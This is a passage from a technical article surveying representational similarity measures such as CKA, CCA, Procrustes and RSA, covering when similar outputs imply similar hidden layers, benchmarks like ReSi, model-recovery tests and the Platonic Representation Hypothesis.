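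The error is smallest when $b=0$ and $a^2=\sqrt2$, so the best hidden layer contains only fraud, at one particular scale. Rotating this layer changes neither the error nor CKA. Braun and colleagues proved more generally that in the solutions that tolerate weight noise best, the training data fully determine the table of dot products between inputs. They call such representations task-specific, and call a representation task-agnostic if its table depends on which of the optimal weights the network has.

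Noise in the inputs doesn't narrow the choice, because the resulting error depends only on the product $W_2W_1$, which is the same for networks 1 and 2. Performance on new data also depends only on this product, so neither good generalization nor tolerance of noisy inputs favours one hidden representation over another.

The weights of a finished network don't normally fluctuate, but training often favours small weights, either because it penalizes large ones or because it starts from small random values. The solutions with the smallest weights are task-specific too. Braun and colleagues therefore suggest that networks may come to resemble one another because of these training preferences, and not simply because they perform the same task. Even so, minimizing the weights and minimizing sensitivity to weight noise generally lead to different tables, so two such networks can match imperfectly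 under RSA even if they compute the same function.

To see how this affects comparisons, Braun and colleagues let networks drift randomly among equally good solutions. Linear regression predicted one hidden layer from another slightly better when the two networks computed the same function, but the kind of solution mattered more. We can see why in the bank's networks, where network 2's hidden layer predicts network 1's perfectly, but network 1's explains only 1% of the variance in network 2's. RSA scores between task-specific networks stayed constant, but they fluctuated unpredictably when either network was task-agnostic.

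Nonlinear networks can also change their internal representations without changing their outputs. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden neurons to read handwritten digits, then altered it until its activations on 1,024 training images resembled a picture of two elephants. Its predicted labels stayed the same on the whole training set. They also made changes that preserve every output exactly, such as adding neurons with outgoing weights of zero, or duplicating neurons and halving the outgoing weights. These changes didn't harm test performance, but the altered networks deteriorated faster than the originals when the researchers added noise to the weights.

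### When close probabilities are not close enough

The last hidden layer of a classifier or language model has less freedom than these examples suggest. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, studied models of the form

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y')\big)}.$$

The embedding $f(x)$ is the vector of $M$ activations in the last hidden layer for input $x$, and the unembedding $g(y)$ is a vector of output weights for label $y$. In a language model, the labels are the possible next tokens.

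A known theorem says that if two such models give exactly the same probabilities, their embeddings are usually the same up to an invertible linear transformation. To see why, choose a reference label $y_0$. The formula gives

$$\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y_0\mid x)}=f(x)\cdot\big(g(y)-g(y_0)\big).$$

Take $M$ other labels and make the vectors $g(y)-g(y_0)$ the columns of a matrix $L$. If a second model, with embedding $f'$ and matrix $L'$, has the same probabilities, then $L^\top f(x)=L'^\top f'(x)$, and so

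$$f(x)=(L^\top)^{-1}L'^\top f'(x).$$

This step requires an invertible $L$, which means the output vectors must span all $M$ dimensions. Language models easily satisfy this condition because they have far more tokens than dimensions. The bank's small networks don't, because they have two hidden neurons but only one output, which is why networks 1 and 2 can differ so much.

In practice, no two separately trained models have identical probabilities. Nielsen and colleagues proved that two models' embeddings can be far from any linear relation even when the KL divergence between the models is arbitrarily small.

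A classifier with four labels and two-dimensional embeddings shows the idea. Picture the output vectors as hands on a clock, with "cat" at 12, "dog" at 3, "truck" at 6 and "ship" at 9, and let each photo's embedding have length 1 and point straight at the correct label. A second model has "dog" and "truck" the other way round, and the photos of dogs and trucks have moved with their labels. Both models give every photo the right label, with the same confidence. They differ only in which wrong labels come second and last. If the output vectors have length $\rho$, the KL divergence works out as

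$$\frac{\rho\,(1-e^{-\rho})}{e^{\rho}+2+e^{-\rho}}.$$

This is about 0.13 for $\rho=3$ and 0.0005 for $\rho=10$, because longer output vectors leave less probability for the wrong labels. The embeddings don't change with $\rho$, so mean CCA and linear CKA between them both stay at 0.5. In the pairs that Nielsen and colleagues constructed, KL fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 while mean CCA never rose above about 0.001.

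The theorem applies only when there are more labels than dimensions. With enough dimensions, all the labels can be equally far apart, and swapping two of them is then a reflection. The theorem therefore covers a typical language model but not a ten-category classifier with 512 neurons in its last layer. A compressed language model with a low KL will usually still resemble its original internally, but this is because it started from the same weights, not because the KL is low.

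Something like the swapped labels can arise in training. Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with only two neurons in the last hidden layer. In one model, photos of trucks lay between those of automobiles and ships, and in another, between those of automobiles and horses. The two models had nearly equal test losses (1.19 and 1.18) but a mean CCA of 0.55, so models can perform equally well with different representations. However, the KL between these two was 1.13, so the result doesn't show that trained networks with a tiny KL between them can have different representations. The last hidden layer also had far fewer neurons than is normal for such a network.

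### A stricter distance between outputs

KL divergence hardly responds to changes in unlikely labels, because it weights each label by its probability. Nielsen and colleagues define a distance that uses the logarithms of the probabilities without this weighting. For a label $y$, its main ingredient is

$$\mathrm{sd}_x\!\left[\frac{\log p(y\mid x)}{\psi(y)}-\frac{\log p'(y\mid x)}{\psi'(y)}\right].$$

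Here $\mathrm{sd}_x$ is the standard deviation over inputs, and $\psi(y)$ is the standard deviation of $\log p(y\mid x)-\log p(y_0\mid x)$ in the same model. The full distance takes the largest such value over the labels. It also includes a similar term with inputs and labels swapped, and two terms that usually matter little. On a log scale, a fall in probability from 0.001 to 0.000001 counts as much as a fall from 1 to 0.001, so the order of the unlikely labels matters. For the constructed pairs, this distance stayed at about 1.32 while KL went to zero.

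If the distance is at most $\epsilon$, the dissimilarity between the two representations is at most $2M\epsilon$, where $M$ is the number of dimensions and a dissimilarity of 0 means the representations match up to a suitable linear change. This guarantee is informative only when $\epsilon$ is below $1/(2M)$, which is 0.25 for two dimensions and about 0.0001 for 4,096. The two CIFAR-10 models were about 1.55 apart, much too far for the guarantee to apply. In experiments with artificial data, wider networks tended to be closer by this distance and to have more similar representations, even where the guarantee was uninformative.

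*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) gives a related result for the distance between two models' logits. This distance is zero exactly when their representations are linearly equivalent, and otherwise

$$d_{\text{rep}}\le C\,\frac{d_{\text{logit}}}{\sigma_{\min}},$$

where $C$ is a constant and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value of a matrix built from the output vectors. If those vectors barely extend in some direction, $\sigma_{\min}$ is small and the limit is loose. The embeddings can then differ a lot in that direction with little effect on the logits.

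### An easy feature and a hard one

These theorems establish what is possible, but not what networks usually learn. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks on tasks where they knew exactly what each network had to compute.

In the basic experiment, a small network was trained to compute two features of 32 binary inputs, each through a separate output. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. Knowing any three of those four inputs gives no information about the hard feature. The network learned both features and made no mistakes on new examples.

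Lampinen and colleagues then measured how much of the variance in the last hidden layer each feature explained. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a later article, puts the shares at over 50% for the easy feature and around 5% for the hard one. When the researchers kept only the two highest-variance directions, the network's output was still perfectly accurate for the easy feature but at chance for the hard one.

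The hard feature was important to the network despite its small share of the variance. Lampinen and colleagues shifted the activations along the direction associated with one feature. This reversed the network's answer about that feature on every test input, and it changed answers about the other feature only when the shift was extremely large. Reversing the answer took a smaller shift for the hard feature than for the easy one. A low-variance direction can control an output just as well as a high-variance one if the output weights are large enough.

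Part of the imbalance arises because networks usually learn the easy feature first. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The other part arises because there are many ways to compute a hard feature. A network may store intermediate results about the four inputs, and their variance doesn't count towards the hard feature. Training on the hard feature first and also counting the variance from every pattern of its four inputs eliminated the gap.

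The imbalance badly distorts RSA. A network that computed both features looked very similar to one that computed only the easy feature and very different from one that computed only the hard one. Networks that computed the same hard features sometimes looked less like each other than like networks that computed only easy features. CKA would give even more weight to the easy feature, because it squares the variances.

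The low similarity between the hard-task networks may partly reflect real differences in how they work, since they may have reached the same answer through different intermediate steps. Even then, their low RSA similarity would be misleading evidence about what they can do.

Variance also affects later training. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on these representations to predict a label that both features predicted equally well. When both features were strong predictors, the classifiers relied more on the easy one. This supports Kornblith and colleagues' argument that a similarity measure shouldn't ignore variance entirely.

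The bias towards easy features appeared in several types of network, including transformers, but it isn't universal. In residual image networks that classified single objects, shape accounted for more variance than colour, although colour was easier to learn. This reversed when the pictures had more objects and the labels were simpler. Features that were rare in the training data, or that came later in a transformer's output, also tended to account for less variance. These results come from fairly small networks and artificial tasks, so they don't show how much variance any particular skill accounts for in a large language model.

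### The same answers for different reasons

Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, asked whether researchers can explain a closed language model by studying an open one that behaves similarly. They compared eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families on BoolQ, a set of true-or-false questions about short passages. For each prompt $x$, they computed the model's log-odds,

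$$\ell(x)=\log p(\text{true}\mid x)-\log p(\text{false}\mid x).$$

Prediction fidelity is the squared correlation between two models' log-odds across prompts. Attribution fidelity measures whether the models depend on the same parts of the prompt. To compute it, the researchers deleted one sentence at a time, recorded how much each model's log-odds changed, and calculated the squared correlation between the two models' changes.

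The median prediction fidelity was 0.72 and the median attribution fidelity was 0.45. This fits the paper's claim that models can give the same answer but rely on different parts of the input. Random variation doesn't explain the gap, because repeated runs of the same models showed that attribution fidelities of at least 0.91 were possible despite it. When the researchers deleted single words instead of sentences, attribution fidelity fell to 0.17.

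Prediction fidelity partly measures something cruder than it seems to, however. Suppose two models give true statements average log-odds of 5 and false ones −5, with a standard deviation of 2 around each average, and that these deviations are unrelated between the models. Within each group the squared correlation is 0, but over all the statements it is 0.74. The models agree on the answers and on nothing finer. Separating the questions by their correct answer shows that this matters in the real data:

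| Questions included | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| Correct answer "true", both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| Correct answer "false", both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

When both models were right, they agreed more on which sentences mattered than on level of confidence, so models don't always agree more on answers than on reasons.

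Chlenski and colleagues also computed CKA between the last-layer representations of five open models, which form ten pairs. Prediction fidelity increased with CKA, but attribution fidelity tended to decrease. Someone who used CKA to choose an open stand-in for another model might therefore choose one that relies on different evidence. But ten pairs is a small sample, and four of them include the smallest model, a Qwen with 0.5 billion parameters that was unusual in most respects. The relationship between CKA and prediction fidelity is also less surprising than it looks, because the log-odds are essentially a projection of the last layer onto one direction, and linear CKA between two single-number representations is exactly their squared correlation.

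Similar attention patterns were no better a guide to the effects of deletions. Attention weights, which control how much a transformer draws on each part of the prompt, were very similar across the open models, with a median squared correlation of 0.90. But one model's attention weights explained only about 0.2% of the variation in how deletions affected another model's log-odds.

Attributions depend on outputs alone, so two models that gave the same log-odds for every prompt, including the shortened ones, would have identical attributions. These models' attributions disagree because their outputs differ on prompts that the comparison of predictions left out.

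### Which inferences survive

Equal outputs alone don't justify conclusions about hidden layers in general. For the last layer, they support a conclusion about linear equivalence if the probabilities match exactly and the output vectors span the space, or if the probabilities match very closely on a logarithmic scale. A low KL divergence isn't enough. If two models' output vectors span the space but no invertible linear transformation relates their last layers, their probabilities must differ on some input, though perhaps by too little to matter. CCA is a suitable check for linear equivalence, and a low CKA doesn't contradict it.

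Two networks with similar hidden layers may still do different things, because their output weights may use different parts of what the layers share. If the layers match exactly up to an invertible linear change, a linear readout can extract the same information from either. The bank could turn network 3 into a fraud detector by changing only $W_2$. A high CKA doesn't guarantee that a linear readout can extract the same information from both networks. Nor does a low CKA show that either network lacks an ability, since Lampinen and colleagues' networks solved the same hard tasks even though their representations looked dissimilar.

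Neither similar predictions nor a high CKA shows that two models rely on the same evidence. Researchers can test this directly, without access to the hidden layers, by deleting parts of the input and comparing how each model's outputs change.

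## Do the measures rank models correctly when the right answer is known?

No measure ranks models correctly in every case. Several track differences in behaviour fairly well when the networks differ a lot, but most do poorly when the networks differ only in their random starting values. Researchers learned this by testing the measures on collections of networks for which they know the correct score, or can at least defend one.

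### Deleting components and changing seeds

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, said a measure should be sensitive, responding to changes that affect what a network can do, and specific, ignoring changes that don't. They tested linear CKA, Procrustes distance and projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), which did far better than plain averages of the canonical correlations.

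The test of specificity used pairs of BERT models that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes a network's starting weights and the order of its training data. These models behave much alike, so layer 7 of one should be closer to layer 7 of the other than to distant layers of its own network. PWCCA failed the test because it scored the two seventh layers as further apart than layer 7 and any other layer in the same network. CKA did best, and Procrustes succeeded only when the layers within a network were at least four or five apart.

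To test sensitivity, Ding and colleagues deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with those of lowest variance. A linear probe on the full layer distinguished positive from negative film reviews with 80% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. They counted the damage as detectable once the distance from the original layer exceeded the average distance between networks with different seeds.

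| Measure | Components deleted before the damage was detectable | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA's failure follows from its formula. If the variances along the components are $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots$ and only the top $k$ remain, the similarity between the original and the damaged copy is

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i\le k}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}},\qquad s_{\text{Procrustes}}=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i\le k}\lambda_i}{\sum_i\lambda_i}}.$$

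Suppose a layer has 768 components with variances proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Deleting all but the top 23 removes 97% of the components and almost half of the variance. Procrustes similarity with the original layer falls to 0.72, but CKA is still 0.987.

Ding and colleagues then turned these tests into a benchmark. In each collection of representations, they took the one with the highest accuracy as the reference. For all the others, they computed the rank correlation between distance from the reference and difference in accuracy:

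| What varied | Accuracy on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT: seed and layer | Probe: does a sentence answer a question? | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| BERT: seed and deleted components | Probe: film reviews | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| BERT: fine-tuning seed | HANS | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| BERT: pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentences with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| BERT: pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentences with numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
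| Image network: seed | Corrupted photos | 0.06 | 0.04 | – |

PWCCA has no score for the image networks because their layers had more neurons than there were images. On the language tasks, Procrustes was usually close to the best measure, but its average correlation of 0.58 was only slightly higher than CKA's 0.56 and PWCCA's 0.54.

Most surprisingly, Ding and colleagues found that distances computed only on ordinary examples partly predicted accuracy on HANS, a set of sentences built to expose shortcuts. They compared the 100 BERT copies that McCoy and colleagues trained, which performed almost identically on ordinary examples but not on HANS. Some of PWCCA's sensitivity to random seeds, which looked like a fault in the first test, therefore reflects real differences in ability.

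This would be hard to use for choosing a model, though, because the reference was the copy with the best accuracy on HANS, and finding that copy requires labelled HANS examples. If the reference were a mediocre copy, a model far from it could be either better or worse.

Correlations are much weaker in the last three rows, which Ding and colleagues offer as a challenge for future measures. They suggest that accuracy may have varied too little in these collections, or that differences from pretraining and fine-tuning are hard to account for together.

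### Six tests of 24 measures

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) is a much broader benchmark, covering 24 measures, 14 architectures and seven datasets of text, images and graphs (networks of linked items, such as papers that cite each other).

Two of its six tests use the models' predictions to define the right answer. Both compare ten models that differ only in their random seeds. One checks whether pairs with less similar representations also differ more in accuracy, and the other checks whether they differ more in their individual outputs. Individual outputs give a finer standard than accuracy.

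In three other tests, the right answer comes from how the researchers trained the models. In one, some models learned from true labels and others from partly or completely random ones. In another, the training inputs contained an artificial clue to the label, which was reliable for some models and useless for others. In the third, the researchers altered the training examples, a common way to make models more robust, and varied the amount of alteration between models. In each case, models with the same training should be more similar to one another than to the rest. The sixth test compares layers within a network, where neighbouring layers should be more alike than distant ones.

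For the three tests with groups, Klabunde and colleagues sorted all pairs of models by similarity and scored how consistently pairs from the same group came first. A perfect ordering scores 1, and the score for a random ordering depends on the number of groups. With two groups of five models, 20 of the 45 pairs are from the same group, so a random ordering scores about 0.44. With five groups of five, it scores about 0.17.

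Linear CKA ranked first overall for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of nearest neighbours shared by two representations by the number of distinct neighbours across both, ranked first for vision. Neighbour-based measures also did well on graphs. Procrustes was consistently in the top half, while RSA and SVCCA didn't stand out.

The rankings varied just as much from test to test. In this table, the first number in each cell is for BERT on film reviews and the second is for ResNet18, an image network, on photos:

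| Test | CKA | Procrustes | PWCCA | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in accuracy | −0.06 / 0.36 | −0.14 / 0.21 | −0.33 / −0.02 | 0.17 / −0.11 |
| Difference in outputs | 0.48 / 0.30 | 0.40 / 0.24 | −0.32 / 0.13 | 0.54 / 0.36 |
| Random labels | 0.59 / 1.00 | 0.49 / 0.72 | 0.27 / 0.81 | 0.35 / 1.00 |
| Artificial clues | 0.38 / 1.00 | 0.43 / 1.00 | 0.32 / 0.99 | 0.64 / 1.00 |
| Altered training examples | 0.61 / 0.90 | 0.52 / 0.71 | 0.35 / 0.90 | 0.39 / 0.79 |
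| Order of layers | 0.96 / 0.87 | 0.99 / 0.55 | 1.00 / 0.11 | 0.96 / 0.55 |

The accuracy test is the most relevant to ability, and the measures did poorly on it. PWCCA's correlation of −0.33 means that the BERT models it scored as more alike tended to differ more in accuracy. Across all 24 measures, the highest correlation was 0.35 for BERT and 0.36 for ResNet18. With 45 pairs of models, the best of 24 independent measures would reach about 0.3 by chance even if none were related to accuracy. The best correlations with differences in outputs were higher, at 0.56 for BERT and 0.45 for ResNet18.

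Small decisions, such as whether to rescale the activations to a common size, also mattered. On BERT models trained with random labels, Procrustes scored 0.49 with the usual rescaling and 0.86 without it. The overall size of the activations apparently helps to show whether a model has memorized random labels, and rescaling removes that information.

Klabunde and colleagues recommend CKA or the related distance correlation for language, Jaccard similarity for vision and neighbour-based measures for graphs. They caution that they couldn't fully control what the models learned. Two models trained on the same clues might use them differently, and a measure that detected this would score lower. The benchmark also covers only the last hidden layer, except in the test on the order of layers.

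Researchers have since used ReSi to promote new measures. Khandait and Gerken (2026), in *From Layers to Networks*, claim the best results so far on its accuracy and output tests for language and vision, with variants of CKA and distance correlation. They convert a network's centred table of similarities, $C$, into the probabilities of a random walk from input to input:

$$P=\tfrac1N\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top+\alpha C.$$

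One variant combines several layers, and another compares two networks after $t$ steps of the walk. Because the rows and columns of $C$ sum to zero, $P^t$ is $\tfrac1N\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top+\alpha^tC^t$. Taking $t$ steps is therefore the same as applying CKA to $C^t$, which raises the variance along each direction to the power $t$. In the bank's example, two steps would make language count 100 million times as much as fraud, compared with 10,000 times for ordinary CKA. The $t$-step variant should respond even less to deleting weak components, so a measure that does well on ReSi could still fail the sensitivity test of Ding and colleagues.

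### Trained networks, architectures and behaviour

Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, compared 19 vision models, some of them untrained. They asked how well each measure separates groups of models, using

$$d'=\frac{\mu_{\text{within}}-\mu_{\text{between}}}{\sqrt{(\sigma^2_{\text{within}}+\sigma^2_{\text{between}})/2}}.$$

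The separation score $d'$ is the gap between the average similarity within a group and the average between groups, divided by the typical spread of the similarity scores. For separating trained from untrained networks, $d'$ was 3.73 with Procrustes but only 0.57 with CCA and 0.55 with linear regression. Soft matching best separated convolutional networks from transformers, with a $d'$ of 1.61. It pairs individual neurons, allowing partial matches, instead of rotating the whole representation.

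To decide which separation matters more, Bo and colleagues compared the networks' behaviour. They trained a linear classifier on each network's second-to-last layer and compared the classifiers' decisions on held-out images from 20 datasets, including sketches, silhouettes, noisy photos, flowers and faces. Every behavioural measure clearly separated trained from untrained networks, with a $d'$ of at least 1.68, but none separated the architectures well, and the highest $d'$ was 0.61.

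They then correlated each measure's table of similarities between models with the behavioural table. The correlation was 0.70 for Procrustes, 0.66 for CKA, 0.53 for RSA, 0.30 for linear regression and 0.22 for CCA. On this evidence, Procrustes and CKA are the best choices for finding models that behave alike.

Two features of the design make that conclusion less certain. Untrained networks behave very differently from trained ones, so a measure could get a sizeable correlation just by separating these two groups, even if it ordered the trained networks badly. The datasets also had at most 1,500 images each, while many of the layers had 2,048 or 4,096 neurons. With fewer images than neurons, CCA can't distinguish representations unless researchers first reduce the number of dimensions, so its low score may be a poor guide to how it would do with more data.

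A different measure does best when the standard changes. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Measures*, tested whether four measures could separate families of trained vision models, defined by architecture and by whether training used labels. RSA separated them best, with a $d'$ of 3.95, followed by soft matching (3.59), Procrustes (3.03) and linear regression (2.02). But families with different architectures may behave almost identically, as Bo and colleagues found, so a measure that separates them well may be responding to differences that have little effect on behaviour. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their standard rests on the intuition that members of a family should be alike.

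### Is behaviour a fair standard?

CKA and Procrustes describe how a network arranges its inputs, and nobody designed them to predict accuracy. Two networks can compute the same outputs from different hidden layers, as the bank's small networks did. A low similarity score for those layers is correct, but a behavioural test would count it as a mistake. Bo and colleagues accept that a measure can be valid even when it doesn't match behaviour.

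Difference in accuracy is an especially crude standard, because two equally accurate models can make different mistakes. A measure that places two such models far apart reflects their behavior correctly but scores worse by this standard. Ding and colleagues expect correlations well below 1, because a test of accuracy covers only one of the many kinds of difference that a distance between representations has to cover. They look for measures that do consistently well across many tests.

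Ding and colleagues object to avoiding the problem by defining dissimilarity as the difference in accuracy on a few chosen tasks, because a small set of tasks can miss important differences. For instance, the BERT copies looked equal on ordinary examples, but a measure of their internal geometry gave some indication that they weren't.

The defence works for researchers who only want to describe representations, but many want to draw conclusions about function. Bo and colleagues describe neuroscientists who take high similarity between a network and a brain region as evidence that both serve the same purpose. That inference requires a measure that tracks function, so it is fair to test whether the measure does. The same applies to anyone who uses a similarity score to judge ability, and the near-zero correlations among models with different seeds are a serious problem for them.

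### Recovering a known network

Another kind of test, called model recovery, avoids the dispute about behaviour. Researchers generate data from a known network, compare the data with several candidate networks, and check whether the measure scores the network that produced the data as the closest match.

In *System Identification of Neural Systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) tested methods for comparing networks with brains by replacing the brain recordings with activations from six known vision networks. They usually sampled 3,000 neurons per layer. The candidates had the same six architectures. The correct candidate normally had different random starting weights from the target, but for MLP-Mixer the two networks were identical.

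With linear regression, the correct architecture had the highest score for most layers, but some layers of ResNet18 matched CORnet-S better than they matched another ResNet18. Unlike ResNet18, CORnet-S has recurrent connections, which feed activity back into earlier steps. If ResNet18 had been a brain region, a researcher would have wrongly concluded that it had such connections. CKA ranked the correct architecture first for every target tested, though sometimes by a small margin. The margin grew when Han and colleagues used all the neurons instead of a sample.

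Both methods identified networks less well when the images showed textures and noise instead of objects or natural scenes. Han and colleagues conclude that more natural images would help, but they had only 135 textures and noise images, compared with at least 3,000 of each other kind. They measured success with

$$\frac{\text{score of the correct model}-\text{average score of the others}}{\text{score of the correct model}+\text{average score of the others}}.$$

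Width inflation alone could lower this index for raw CKA. Suppose the true similarities are 0.8 for the correct model and 0.4 for the others, and every layer has 3,000 neurons with evenly spread variance. With 3,000 images, the raw scores would be about 0.90 and 0.70, and the index would be 0.125. With 135 images, the scores would be about 0.991 and 0.974, and the index would be 0.009. Variance in real activations is less evenly spread, so the effect would be smaller, but the number of images may explain part of the difference.

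In a harder test, the researchers removed the target's exact architecture from the candidates and checked only whether the scores could identify if the target used convolution, which combines nearby parts of an image, or attention, which can combine distant ones. They compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers with three targets. Scores varied widely within each class, and the two classes did not differ significantly in 15 of the target layers for CKA and 10 for regression. The score therefore depended heavily on which models of each class the researchers happened to include.

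These were favourable conditions, because the activations contained no noise and, in the main test, the correct architecture was always available.

### When the best-fitting model is the wrong one

Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, added realistic noise. They started from THINGS, a dataset in which people saw photos of three objects and chose the odd one out. Researchers often fit a network to such judgements by transforming its activations $X$ with a matrix $W$ and computing the similarity between each pair of photos:

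$$S=(XW)(XW)^\top,\qquad P(a\text{ is odd})=\frac{e^{S_{bc}/T}}{e^{S_{ab}/T}+e^{S_{ac}/T}+e^{S_{bc}/T}}.$$

The odd one out is the photo left out of the most similar pair. The temperature $T$ sets how random the choices are. If a cat and a dog have a similarity of 2, both have a similarity of 0 to a truck, and $T$ is 1, the model chooses the truck as the odd one out 79% of the time.

Avitan and Golan fitted a separate $W$ for each of 20 vision networks to 4.5 million human judgements, and set $T$ so that the simulated choices were as variable as people's. They then used each fitted network in turn to generate artificial judgements. From these judgements alone, they fitted a new $W$ for each of the 20 original networks, including the one that had generated the data. Recovery succeeded if that network predicted held-out judgements best.

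The procedure correctly identified the network that had produced the data less than 20% of the time with a few thousand training judgements, less than 50% with 100,000, and less than 80% even with 4.2 million. Guessing would succeed 5% of the time. The procedure also erred systematically, repeatedly picking OpenAI's CLIP ResNet-50 when another network had produced the data.

Reducing every network to 500 dimensions didn't improve recovery, even though wide layers might otherwise have an advantage because their larger $W$ has more adjustable numbers. In a larger set of 30 networks, Avitan and Golan tried an easier test, checking only whether the winner had the same type of training (with labels, without labels, or with images and text together) as the network that generated the data. It did in only 73.7% of cases.

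The main cause seems to be how far $W$ changes a network's original geometry. Fitting to human judgements moved all 20 networks towards a similar arrangement of the photos. Networks whose geometry changed a lot produced judgements that other networks could predict more easily, and networks that began close to the human arrangement, such as CLIP ResNet-50, had an advantage in predicting them. Recovery was also harder when the fitted representation had more effective dimensions.

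Restricting $W$ improved recovery but made the networks less accurate at predicting people's choices. On the real human data, the most flexible fit predicted best, and several networks came close to the highest accuracy that the variability in people's answers allows. No network was significantly better than all the others, so better predictions made the networks harder to tell apart.

The exact recovery rates depend on the 20 networks and the task, and Avitan and Golan caution that these rates don't carry over to brain recordings, which have a different structure. They suggest choosing photos on which the candidate networks disagree, since more judgements of randomly chosen photos helped only up to a point. In a real study, none of the candidates is the actual process behind people's choices, so a method that always recovers the right network when it is among the candidates could still mislead.

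## Does growing similarity between stronger models reflect growing ability?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared representation of the world, even when they differ in architecture, training objective and type of data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, images and text are the shadows, and models gradually recover the reality that casts them. If this is right, a model's similarity to other strong models would show how well it has captured reality, and researchers might use this similarity, which the paper calls alignment, to judge ability without test questions.

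### The evidence for convergence

In their first test, Huh and colleagues counted how many of 19 image-classification tasks each of 78 vision models could solve. They grouped the models by this count and measured the mutual nearest-neighbour score within each group, using ten neighbours and 1,000 photos of places. Models in the groups that solved more tasks were more similar to one another.

However, the models differed in training data as well as ability. Sixty of the 78 were fairly small networks trained with similar methods on many different image collections, some synthetic. Weak models may therefore have differed from one another partly because they had learned from very different images.

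The second test compared language models with vision models. Each vision model processed 1,024 images from Wikipedia, each language model read the captions, and the researchers checked whether each image had the same neighbours as its caption. Language models that predicted text better had more neighbours in common with the vision models. Alignment with DINOv2, a vision model from Meta, also rose with language models' scores on a commonsense test. Its relation to scores on school maths problems was far from linear, and Huh and colleagues compare it to the sudden "emergence" of an ability.

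The highest alignment in the comparison of language and vision models was only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, meaning that an image and its caption shared an average of 1.6 of their ten nearest neighbours. Unrelated representations would share about 0.1 neighbours, so the overlap is real, but most neighbours still differ. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a major difference between the models.

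The trend also depended on how Huh and colleagues measured similarity. CKA showed only a very weak trend, even among models of the same type, and they found no strong alignment when they used the last token of each caption. For their main results, they averaged over each caption's tokens and took the highest score among all pairs of layers. They argue that CKA is too strict because it also compares the similarity that models assign to unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates. When they restricted CKA to nearest neighbours, the trend became clearer as the neighbourhoods became smaller.

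### What the theory predicts

Huh and colleagues worked out what the shared representation would be in an idealized world. This world is a series of events, and each event has exactly one picture and one description. A network learns to distinguish observations that occur close together in time from random pairs, a method called contrastive learning. Under suitable conditions, the best solution gives two observations' activations the dot product

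$$f(x_a)\cdot f(x_b)=\log\frac{P(x_a,x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)}+c.$$

The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance. If two events each make up 10% of observations, they would occur together in 1% of pairs by chance. If they occur together in 5% instead, the value is $\ln 5$, about 1.6. Pictures and descriptions correspond one to one, so they have the same pattern of co-occurrence. A vision network and a language network would therefore learn the same table of dot products, apart from the constant $c$.

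As a check on real data, Huh and colleagues built one map of colours from how often colours appear near each other in photos, and another from language models' representations of colour words. Both maps roughly matched the way people perceive colours.

Under the idealized theory, the two networks should not only share neighbours but also have a linear CKA of exactly 1, because centring removes the constant. Real models score far lower, partly because pictures and texts rarely contain the same information. A caption leaves out most of what a photo shows, and no photo can easily express "I believe in the freedom of speech". Huh and colleagues tested this explanation by shortening detailed captions to various lengths. Longer captions gave higher alignment with the images, even though the models were the same.

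### Neighbours agree, but distances do not

Larger language models have wider layers, which raise the CKA score expected by chance. Gröger and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison of language and vision models with scores calibrated against shuffled pairings. They used 12 language models and 17 vision models, and for each similarity measure they correlated the scores with the language models' ranking by how well they predict text.

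| Measure | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

The trend in CKA and other global measures largely disappeared, while the trend in neighbour-based measures remained. A correlation shows how consistently a score rises, not how steeply, so the raw correlation of 0.86 is compatible with the very weak CKA trend that Huh and colleagues saw. The correlation of 0.45 is still above zero, so some global convergence could remain.

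Gröger and colleagues also checked whether models agree on the distances between nearby inputs. They used a version of CKA with a kernel so narrow that only close neighbours count, and it showed no alignment after calibration. The models increasingly agreed on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours are. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and present it as a refinement of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, since models with the same overall geometry must have the same neighbours, but the reverse isn't true.

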